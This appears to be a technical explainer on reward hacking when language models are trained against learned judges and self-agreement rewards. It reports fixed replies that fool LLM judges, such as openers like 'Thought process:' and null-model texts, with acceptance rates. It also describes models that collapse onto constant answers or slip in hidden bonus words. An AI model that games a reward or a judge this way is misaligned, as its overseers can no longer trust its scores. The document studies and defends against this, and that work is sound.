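With an answer key, a designer can compute a constant answer's expected score from the base rates. Many tasks have no key that a program can apply, because a good response can take many forms or because nobody yet knows the answer. Trainers then often use a learned judge, or they sample several answers to each question and reward the ones that agree. In both cases, a constant answer's expected score depends on how a model behaves, so the designer has to measure it or work it out from the reward rule.

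### A fixed reply at the top of a leaderboard

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three chatbot benchmarks with "null models", programs that return the same text for every instruction. For each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 judge picked the better of two responses, one from the null model and one from a reference model. The best null model had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified score was 8.96.

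Correcting for length made the result worse. The correction offsets judges' tendency to favour long responses, and because the fixed text was short, it raised the text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

The winning text was built to mislead the judge, so it is closer to tampering than to an ordinary constant answer. Fixed texts containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of the time. The judge was a model from November 2023, so the 86.5% is a historical result, not an estimate for current judges. The gap between the two kinds of text still matters for testing, because trying only a few ordinary constant answers can suggest a floor near zero when the real one is much higher.

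### The run that shrank to openers

During training, a model can learn a fixed reply that a judge accepts, even though nobody designed that reply. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the question, a reference answer and the model's response, then replied YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the model's divergence from its starting behaviour rose sharply. The model had learned to write only the opening of a solution, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting it.

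The judge had the correct answer in its prompt, and the responses contained no answer to compare with it. The researchers submitted ten fixed replies to a range of judges to find out how common this error was. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these replies to questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Blank space | ":" | "Thought process:" | Highest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
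| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 49.2% | 67.0% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 49.9% | 31.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 4.7% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| General-Verifier | 26.7% | 0.9% | 17.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
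| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each figure is the expected reward for sending that reply to every question, so the last column gives a lower bound on the judge's floor score. For Qwen2.5-72B this bound is 0.705, so a model would earn more by solving the problems only if the judge accepted over 70.5% of its solutions. A model whose solutions pass half the time would gain about 0.2 per question by always replying "Let's solve this problem step by step." instead.

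A judge's floor can vary widely between question sets. General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 26.7% of these questions but on 66.8% of the competition problems in MATH. Larger judges did not always do better. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the ten replies 51.4% of the time on average, compared with 9.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Asking the judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help and sometimes made the errors more common. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. Perhaps a judge that sees the question sometimes checks whether the reference answers it, rather than whether the response matches the reference. Removing the question works only when the judge can compare the response and the reference without seeing it.

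### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues then trained judges on examples of the failure. They started from 160,000 judged responses that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it NO. They checked that none of these sentences matched any of the ten test replies, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

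The table understates the benefit, because Multi-sub RM already rejected nearly all the fixed replies on that set of questions. On NaturalReasoning, which has open-domain questions, Multi-sub RM accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the retrained 7-billion-parameter judge. The retrained 32-billion-parameter judge still accepted a lone comma on 5.1% of the questions there.

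Adding 20,000 examples labelled NO could have made the judge reject everything, which would also produce a perfect score on this test. The researchers therefore compared its verdicts on ordinary responses with human verdicts. On 500 responses, the smaller judge agreed with humans at a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, so it was still separating right answers from wrong ones.

Later work suggests that such training helps but doesn't work in every setup. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found that a hardened judge prevented all the collapses they had seen in one setup, but reward hacking continued in others.

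### Why agreement rewards any constant

A trainer without an answer key or a judge can reward agreement among the model's own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes a temporary label. Each sample receives a reward of 1 if it matches that label and 0 otherwise.

Under majority voting, a model that always gives the same answer, whether "0", "42" or any other constant, earns 1 on every sample regardless of the true answers. Since 1 is the highest possible score, even a model that solves every problem can only tie with a constant. With an answer key, a skilled model can beat the best constant.

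When the reward is agreement between samples, a model that is often right but sometimes varies gets a lower reward than one that always gives the same answer, even a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and the reward for each sample is the probability that another sample agrees with it. The average reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The model can raise this to 1 by always giving the right answer, always giving the wrong one, or answering "0" to this and every other question.

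Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed the last outcome in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using 16 samples for each vote and the first eight for the update. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

The paper shows two responses from step 846. One question asks how to prepare a sucrose solution, and the model still correctly calculates that it needs 68.4 grams. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel slowed by friction, and the model still derives the right formula. Despite this work, both responses give 0 as the final answer, and they earn full reward because all the other samples also answered 0. According to the paper, the model gives this answer regardless of the problem.

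Some models avoid this failure. With majority voting, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, improved on both mathematics and science, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. A version of Llama-3.2-3B improved under majority voting after Rahman and colleagues trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. Such preparation makes the majority answer more likely to be right early on, which may be why it helped, but a constant answer would still earn the maximum reward.

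### Agreement that outruns accuracy

Milder versions of the problem can look like successful training. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, once with majority votes as labels and once with the true answers. With majority votes, the share of samples that gave the most common answer rose much faster than with the true answers and soon reached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

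Voting still raised accuracy from 7.5% before training to 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for training on the true answers. The 62.7% figure partly reflects learning the answers, since the researchers trained and tested on the same problems. Once the samples agreed, the reward provided no further learning signal, whether the shared answer was right or wrong.

The proposed remedy gives less weight to questions whose samples contain very few distinct answers. Together with a better way of choosing the temporary label, it raised accuracy on AIME to 23.5%, a gain of less than half a problem. The weight multiplies every advantage on a question by the same positive number, so it weakens the push towards the leading answer but doesn't reverse it.

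Another approach is to reward agreement within the reasoning. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that answering "0" to every mathematics problem can get a high reward under majority voting. Their method, CoVo, samples several solutions and checks after each step which of the sampled final answers is most likely under the model. A solution gets a higher reward if its own final answer becomes the most likely one early and remains so.

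By itself, this doesn't remove the incentive to give a constant answer. If all the samples end in "0", it is the only candidate answer, so it ranks first at every step and each solution earns the maximum for consistency. CoVo therefore relies on a curiosity bonus for less predictable reasoning steps. A model might be able to earn that bonus by varying its reasoning and still answering "0", much as the science model did.

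In the published comparison, however, plain majority voting (TTRL) didn't collapse. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, CoVo solved 68.2% of the MATH-500 problems and TTRL solved 67.8%, a difference of two problems. These results show that CoVo can train a model without labels, but they provide little evidence about whether it prevents collapse, since TTRL avoided collapse too.

### A proof of collapse for a single question

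Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse how the answers to one question change under an agreement reward. Let p_i be the probability of answer i, which is also the chance that another sample agrees with it. In the simpler of the two update rules they study, the logit of answer i changes at the rate

p_i − Σ_j p_j².

The sum is the average reward, so answers that are more common than this average gain and the others lose. For any two answers, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities changes at the rate

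d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁ − p₂.

If answer 1 is ahead, the right-hand side is positive, so that answer's lead grows. The right-hand side then stays above some fixed positive number, because the leading one of n answers always has a probability of at least 1/n. The ratio therefore increases without limit, and the probability of every other answer goes to zero.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and another wrong answer 25% of the time. The average reward is 0.345, so the logits change at rates of +0.055, +0.005 and −0.095. The right answer gains a little at first, but the leading wrong answer gains more and eventually takes all the probability.

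The argument assumes that one answer starts out more likely than the others, that training follows the exact average update, that nothing encourages exploration, and that each answer to the question has its own adjustable logit. The last assumption is the least realistic. The proof shows that, for each question, the model settles on the answer it initially favoured, which may differ between questions. A model that settles on the right answer to every question has therefore also "collapsed" in this sense.

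Shared weights can make these separate collapses end on the same answer. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options, using one small set of shared weights. The model came to favour the same letter on most questions. On some, its preferred letter changed after the collapse, which can't happen under the single-question theory. This fits the second section's explanation that a tendency shared by all tasks is easier to learn than a separate rule for each.

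### How much exploration prevents a collapse

An exploration term encourages a model to spread its answers out. Trainers usually choose its strength by trial and error, but Hwang and Hwang calculate the strength required in several cases. In the simplest, a term with coefficient c pulls the probabilities towards giving all n answers equally often. The outcome depends on two thresholds:

- Below c = 1/n, almost every starting point ends close to a single answer.
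- Above c = n/(4(n − 1)), every starting point ends with all answers equally likely.
- Between the two, the outcome depends on how concentrated the model is at the start.

With ten answers, the thresholds are 0.10 and about 0.28. If the most likely answer has probability M < 1/2 and the others are equally likely, preventing a collapse requires a coefficient c > (n/(n − 1)) · M(1 − M). That minimum is 0.18 when the leading answer has a probability of 20% and 0.23 when it has 30%. Once the leading answer reaches 50%, c must exceed about 0.28, so a coefficient that would have prevented a collapse may be too small to undo it.

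These values don't apply directly to majority voting. With ten answers and groups of 16, its thresholds are 0.36 and 0.77, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 when each sample's reward is the share of the other samples that agree with it. Majority voting gives the leading answer more than its proportional share of the reward, so more exploration is needed to offset that advantage.

A bonus for rare answers shows how GRPO affects the strength required. If N of a group's G samples give an answer, each of them receives an extra c · ln(G/N). Near a collapse, a mixed group usually contains G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The common answer earns 1 + c · ln(G/(G − 1)), and the other earns c · ln G. The rare answer therefore scores higher only if

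c > 1/ln(G − 1),

which is 0.51 for groups of eight.

This calculation adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the trainer instead adds the bonus to the advantage after that division, the gap between the two answers has already grown. For a group with one dissenting sample, the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, which is 0.33 for eight samples. Dividing by it makes the gap about three times as large, so the coefficient needed to close the gap is also about three times as large. A model whose answers are still varied needs a slightly smaller coefficient.

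| Bonus for rare answers | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added before the division | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Added after, answers still varied (free-form) | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Added after, near collapse | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, using groups of eight. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that gave an answer, and excluded problems whose answers were nearly unanimous from the start.

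Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed after 200 steps. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, at most 2% had collapsed in any of six runs. The same bonus added after the division had almost no effect, and 62% to 77% of the problems collapsed. In runs with other coefficients, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after it, in line with the predictions.

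The evidence for reversing a collapse is narrower. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers slowly strengthened the exploration term in a collapsed model, and the model began to vary its answers again close to the predicted threshold. None of the free-form runs started from a collapsed model, so returning to an earlier checkpoint is still the better-supported repair for a model that writes full solutions.

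### What the bonus can't do

Preventing the collapse didn't make the model better at answering. The table gives results on the 128 problems.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 32 | Right when a reward model picks from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | | 60.3% |
| Voting, no bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Voting, bonus before the division | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

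With the bonus, the model was only slightly more likely to be right on a single attempt than before training. Without it, the model improved by concentrating on its majority answers, but it stopped producing the right answer on more problems. The bonus is therefore more useful when something else will choose among the samples. Even then, choosing from samples the model produced before training gave the best result, so both kinds of training made it worse for that purpose. The choice of problems partly explains this, since voting does poorly when the initial majority is so often wrong.

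An exploration term that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that such terms preserve the order of the answers' probabilities in their single-question model. If a wrong answer starts out more probable than the right one, exploration can keep the right answer in the samples, but the wrong answer will remain more probable. Changing the order requires information that distinguishes right from wrong, such as a verifier or some true labels.

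### Subtracting agreement between different questions

Before trainers began using agreement rewards, economists and computer scientists studied the similar problem of how to pay crowd workers for honest labels when nobody knows the right ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed paying two workers when their labels for the same item agree, and reducing the payment the more their labels for different items agree. This approach belongs to a field called peer prediction.

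Suppose two raters label solutions as correct or incorrect. One rater gives label x_i to item i, the other gives y_i to the same item, and the score also uses their labels on two other items, j and k:

score = 1[x_i = y_i] − 1[x_j = y_k].

Each bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. If both raters always answer "correct", they agree on the same item and across different items, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If they guess at random, they agree as often on the same item as across different items, so the average score is also 0.

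The next table applies this score to the running example, in which 70% of solutions are correct. Each of the two verifiers is right on 65% of the correct solutions and 65% of the incorrect ones, and their errors are independent.

| Both raters | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Correct" at random 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
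| Verifiers, right on 65% of each class | 0.545 | 0.507 | 0.038 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| "Correct" for algebra, "incorrect" for geometry | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The subtraction corrects for chance agreement, as the numerator of Cohen's kappa does. When the raters' errors are independent, the average score is 2π(1 − π) · J₁ · J₂, where π is the share of correct solutions and J₁ and J₂ are the raters' values of Youden's J. As long as both values are positive, each rater can raise the average score by separating correct from incorrect solutions more accurately, even though the score is calculated without an answer key.

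In the last row, the raters' errors aren't independent. Two raters who both follow the topic rule earn as much as two perfect raters, though neither reads the solutions. If both instead answer "correct" whenever the problem has an even number of words, and this splits the items evenly, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than perfect raters do. For mathematics problems with many possible answers, a model could earn nearly the maximum by repeating the first number in each question.

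The score therefore works only under fairly strong assumptions:

- The true answer is the only thing that makes the raters agree on an item.
- The items come from the same mixture, and each rater uses the same rule for all of them.
- Both raters are better than chance. If both reverse their labels, they earn the same as if both are honest.

Later versions of the method cover more than two answers, but they need further assumptions about how the raters' answers are related.

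Two samples from the same language model clearly break the first condition, because they share all the model's tendencies. Two different models are better, though they may have learned the same shortcuts from similar data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes more open to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

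None of the agreement-reward runs described above used this score, so they don't show how it would work in training. The formula suggests that, like balanced labels, it would remove the reward for a constant answer without helping a collapsed model recover. When a model ignores its input, every answer has an average score of zero, including the rare ones that differ from the constant.

### Testing a judge with replies that deserve nothing

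Before training, a designer can test a judge by sending it fixed replies to a sample of the real training questions. A useful set contains a blank reply, a single punctuation mark, several opening phrases, a refusal and the first sentence of a real solution. If the judge rejects the same reply on all 300 sampled questions, it probably accepts that reply less than 1% of the time. Each reply needs its own test because acceptance rates can differ widely. On the questions in the earlier table, General-Verifier accepted a blank reply 26.7% of the time and a lone full stop 0.4% of the time.

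A program can reject blanks and bare punctuation before they reach the judge. Openers are harder to filter because real solutions also begin with them. No fixed list includes every reply that a model might find. The plain constants in the AlpacaEval experiment would have passed a check for blanks and punctuation.

During training, the designer can test the judge by pairing each of the model's responses with a different question. The judge should reject nearly all of these pairs, except those where the response happens to answer the new question correctly. If the judge accepts many others, the model has found something that earns reward regardless of the question. Because the test uses the model's current responses, it adapts to whatever phrase the model has learned, and it requires only one extra verdict per response.

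### What a second judge adds

A second judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. LLaMA3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B come from different companies, but they accepted "Thought process:" on 73.0% and 67.0% of questions. If both had to approve, the reply would still pass on 49% of questions if their errors were independent, and on 67% if the errors overlapped as much as possible. Pairing Qwen2.5-72B with Claude 4 Sonnet, which accepted the reply on 0.5% of questions, would lower that rate to 0.5% or less. Probe results are therefore a better basis for choosing the second judge than its maker or size.

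The designer can include the second judge in the reward or keep it separate. Including it lowers the floor immediately, but it also rejects some good responses, and the policy can then learn replies that satisfy both judges. A separate judge can't prevent a collapse, but a growing gap between the two judges' scores gives a warning. If the budget allows three judges, two can set the reward and the third can check them.

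### Checking against known answers

A small set of questions with known answers can reveal errors the judges share. With 200 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, so the check will catch a collapse in accuracy but may miss a slow decline. The questions should resemble the training tasks. For open-ended work, people can grade a small sample of responses instead.

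Agreement rewards most need this check against known answers, because agreement can rise whether the shared answer is right or wrong. In the AIME run, only a comparison with the known answers showed that accuracy had levelled off. The check should also be frequent. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science before it collapsed, so a single early test would have missed the collapse that testing every 50 steps would have caught.

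Logging answer frequencies would also have exposed the zeros in the science run. But it would miss a model that confidently gives a different wrong answer to each question. Only checking the model's answers against the known ones would reveal that.

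## How can a reward be hard to game and still learnable?

Balancing labels, scoring by pair and checking explanations each close one loophole. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a reward with no loopholes is almost never possible.

The reward used in training is a proxy for the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The two are *hackable* if changing the policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise. If the model can follow any stochastic policy, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning every policy earns the same. A model can't game a constant reward or learn from it.

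Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot can increase its proxy reward by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, which leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, omitting the kitchen does no harm as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because a plan with a higher proxy reward never cleans fewer rooms.

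This changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, for a proxy reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 1.4. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time, the proxy reward rises to 0.5 and the true reward falls to 0.5.

The proof depends on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected reward is the sum of these discounted frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Policies with equal expected reward therefore lie on flat, parallel surfaces. If two rewards rank policies differently, their surfaces cross at an angle, and in some direction one reward rises while the other falls. A policy that can adjust its probabilities slightly in every direction can move in that one.

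The solution verifier can earn a higher reward while becoming less useful to the user. Let u be its recall on correct solutions and v its recall on incorrect ones. Balanced accuracy gives a reward of 0.5u + 0.5v. If passing a bad solution is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the value to the user is 0.7u + 1.2v, apart from a constant. Moving from u = 0.6 and v = 0.7 to u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 raises the reward from 0.65 to 0.70 but lowers the user's value from 1.26 to 1.23.

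Balanced accuracy is therefore hackable in the formal sense. But both constant answers earn only 0.5 under it, and any verifier whose recalls on the two classes add up to more than 1 earns more. A designer can close the constant-answer loophole despite the theorem, but that doesn't make the reward safe to optimise without limit.

Restricting the set of policies can change the result. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. If the only options were the two constant answers and the verifier that is right on 65% of each class, balanced accuracy would be such a proxy for this user. It ranks the verifier first, as the true reward does, and gives the two constant answers equal scores. Keeping only policies that already score well on the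 proxy doesn't help, because small adjustments in every direction remain possible.

A language model also adjusts its probabilities gradually during training, so it resembles the unrestricted case more than the finite one. But it has far fewer weights than possible responses, so the proof may not strictly cover it. The definition is also severe, since it counts any reversal, however small or hard to reach. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking."

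### What a stricter reward costs

Designers usually respond to a loophole by making the grader check more, such as the reasoning as well as the final answer, so fewer responses pass.

Suppose a model solves each of two tasks 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. If a new reward requires both answers to be right, the success rate falls from 10% to 1%.

| | One task | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|
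| Success per rollout | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Groups of 8 that are mixed | 57% | 8% |
| Rollouts needed per mixed group | 14 | 104 |
| Mixed groups with exactly one success | 67% | 97% |

Each rollout under the stricter reward also takes two responses, so the model must write about 207 responses for each mixed group, compared with 14 before.

The signal is noisier too. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when only one response in a group succeeds, the part of the update that comes from successes depends on that response alone. Training then also reinforces whatever else that response happened to contain.

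The average success rate can hide how many groups contain only successes or only failures. With 16 rollouts per group, *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that 18.5% of groups are entirely wrong when every task has a success rate of 0.1, and 2.8% when the rate is 0.2. A model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 0.1, but none of its groups are mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems of this kind, on which a model had succeeded in all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished on these problems, so the KL penalty dominated the updates and kept the model near its starting behaviour.

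Learned rewards have a similar weakness even when they rank responses well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward's accuracy from its variance. Accuracy is the share of response pairs the reward ranks correctly, and variance is how much its scores differ across the responses a model is likely to write. A reward that scores three likely responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them perfectly, but its variance is very low.

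They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance under the untrained model. For a reward of 0 or 1, V is p(1 − p), so a fall in success from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers V from 0.090 to 0.0099 and roughly doubles this minimum. The real slowdown can be much larger, because the result is only a lower bound and leaves out factors such as response length and the KL penalty.

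For simplified policies in which every response has its own adjustable logit, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower to learn from than a much less accurate one. A reward may also vary enough for one starting model to learn from but too little for another. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy with more variance produced better results than training on the true reward. A designer therefore can't judge whether a reward is too strict without sampling from the model that will train on it.

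### Partial credit and shaping

Partial credit is the most direct way to make rewards vary. In the two-task example, the model gets neither task right 81% of the time, exactly one right 18% of the time and both right 1% of the time. If one right answer earns some credit c, between 0 and 1, the share of groups that contain different rewards rises from 8% to 81%.

The credit, c, can also lead a policy back to a constant answer. When each pair has one correct and one incorrect solution, always answering "correct" earns c per pair and a coin flip earns 0.25 + 0.5c on average, so the constant answer earns less only if c is below 0.5. At c = 0.2, the constant answer earns 0.20, the coin flip 0.35, and the 65%-accurate verifier 0.51 if its errors are independent.

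Standard GRPO weakens this protection because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. When one rollout earns c and the rest earn nothing, this division cancels the size of c, so even a small credit can produce a large update. *Smooth Operator* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning from images, describes the same effect among near-misses, where tiny differences in reward produce large, noisy updates. Its remedy scales the advantages down when the rewards in a group are low, which reduces the noise but must also weaken the signal early in training.

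The opposite mistake is to remove differences that matter. Auriel W warns about rewards that are rounded or clipped so that an excellent action and a mediocre one both earn 1.0.

A correctness gate rewards secondary qualities, such as a good explanation, only if the main answer is right, which limits how much a model can gain from partial credit. Verma recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, and a gate when a model has learned to exploit a reward with several parts. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The two remedies aren't interchangeable, because a gate gives no extra reward in a group where every main answer is wrong.

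*Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, rewards progress without changing how policies rank. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, these terms add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, the total is the same for every episode that starts in the same place. An agent gains nothing by going round in circles, unlike the slide-making agent, which could collect a bonus for every successful review.

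This property also limits what shaping can do in group-relative training. All rollouts in a group start from the same task, so if the trainer scores each one by its total reward, shaping adds the same amount to all of them. Subtracting the group average then removes it. Shaping helps only when the trainer gives credit to individual steps. If the potential isn't 0 at the end, the leftover amount gives partial credit for stopping in a state that looks promising. If a constant answer was the best policy before shaping, it remains the best afterwards.

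### When the model never succeeds

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several remedies on a model that began with no successes. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one branch. On the hard version, with ten branches of ten nodes, it never produced a correct path.

A plain outcome reward, two kinds of step reward, and an objective that encourages varied attempts all failed on the hard version. On a version with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with about 20% success, it learned the task with all four methods.

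The step rewards failed because they also depend on success. One method measures how much each step changes the chance that a continuation will reach the right answer. If no continuation ever does, every step earns zero. The other method estimates this chance with a separate model, the prover. Two provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard tasks gave non-zero step rewards about 50% and 60% of the time, but the trained model still never succeeded. Its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained.

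Mixing in easier tasks worked without changing the algorithm. When half the training tasks had five branches of five nodes, the model also learned the hard version. But when the easy graphs had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, and when they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Easy tasks therefore need to require the same skill as the hard ones, and the designer should log the reward for each kind of task separately.

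These results come from one small model and one artificial task, and the researchers had to write their own versions of several methods. Two practitioners interviewed by Barber and Denain gave similar advice. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the 0% tasks may become learnable later. The other said tasks should draw on common skills.

### Warm-up and rising strictness

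Supervised warm-up, in which the model first imitates worked examples, can also produce the first successes. In the vulnerability-detection study, Li and colleagues found that GRPO performed much worse without it. But starting GRPO after five passes through the examples, rather than three, lowered the final paired score by 9.1% in relative terms. The share of pairs solved at least once in eight attempts fell sharply, which suggests that the model's answers had become too uniform for it to explore.

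The source of the examples mattered even more. In one method, a larger model analysed the code unaided and the researchers kept its correct analyses. In the other, they told the larger model the known flaw and asked it to write an explanation. After warm-up, the model trained on the unaided analyses had about three times the paired score of the model trained on the explanations, which had learned to name flaws and catalogue numbers that had no basis in the code.

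A designer can also start with a lenient grader and make it stricter as the model improves. But the model may settle on a constant answer during the lenient phase. If it already answers "correct" every time when pair scoring begins, every rollout scores 0 and the model can't learn anything from the stricter reward. The lenient reward must therefore give constant answers no advantage either, and the designer should check the recalls before each increase in strictness.

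Ordering the training data from easy to hard didn't help in the vulnerability study. The one-attempt paired score was 18.78%, against 18.77% for random order. Li and colleagues think so many tasks were very hard that the model had few successes to learn from in the later stages.

### How difficulty affects gaming

Li and colleagues found that removing tasks with no variation in reward before training lowered scores, even though such tasks teach nothing. They sampled eight response pairs for each pair of functions and discarded the function pairs where the model got all eight right or all eight wrong. With filtering, the one-attempt paired score fell from 18.77% to 16.02%, a relative loss of 14.65%, and the share of function pairs solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 42.43% to 36.35%. The filtered run still improved on its starting model.

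Eight attempts aren't enough to reliably distinguish a hard task from an impossible one. If the model gets a pair right 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts. A permanent filter therefore removes many pairs that the model might have learned from later. The filter also required both answers to be right, while training rewarded each answer separately, so some discarded pairs would have given a useful signal.

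Methods that adapt during training avoid a permanent decision. One of them, MT-GRPO, reviewed in *EP-GRPO* (2026), preserves the intended mixture of tasks even when some kinds of task produce far more zero-variance groups than others. A designer could keep labels balanced in the same way when dropping zero-variance groups.

Difficulty also affects whether a model finds a loophole. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments by a company that hosts training environments. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B to write short texts that obeyed rules such as using no commas, and secretly added a reward for the word "silver":

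reward = (1 − w) · visible score + w · hidden score.

The visible score measured how well the text obeyed the rules. The table shows how many steps passed before half the responses contained the word.

| Visible reward | Its behaviour in training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| One easy check | At maximum from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | At maximum from the start | 51 |
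| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The strictest reward led to the fastest hacking. When every rollout in a group fails the visible task, or every one passes, only the hidden word makes their rewards differ. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the size of w no longer matters in such a group. A visible task of medium difficulty competes with the hidden reward, but it only delayed the hack.

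Two attempts to forbid the hack also backfired. The researchers banned the letter "v", which made "silver" a violation, but the ban made the visible task harder and the model used the word more often. A prompt telling the model not to write about metals made the hack appear at step 41 instead of step 64.

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe. In a separate story-writing test, a bonus word that appeared in 7.81% of responses before training reached 50% in 11 steps, and one that began at 0.31% took 45 steps. "Tuesday", which began at 0.16%, had reached 47.7% by step 100. All the published starting rates are multiples of 1 in 640, so the rate for "Tuesday" may be based on a single occurrence. The test also provides no evidence about hacks too rare to appear during a run.

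The post gives one result per setting, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. A bonus word also differs from a constant label because the model can include it and still do the task. Hacking isn't always so easy to produce, either. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems, with 26 types of exploit available, produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry a hack from one problem to another.

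### A design procedure

The steps below arrange these findings into a procedure and apply it to the set of 700 correct and 300 incorrect solutions. Nobody has tested the whole procedure against an alternative, and some steps are better supported than others.

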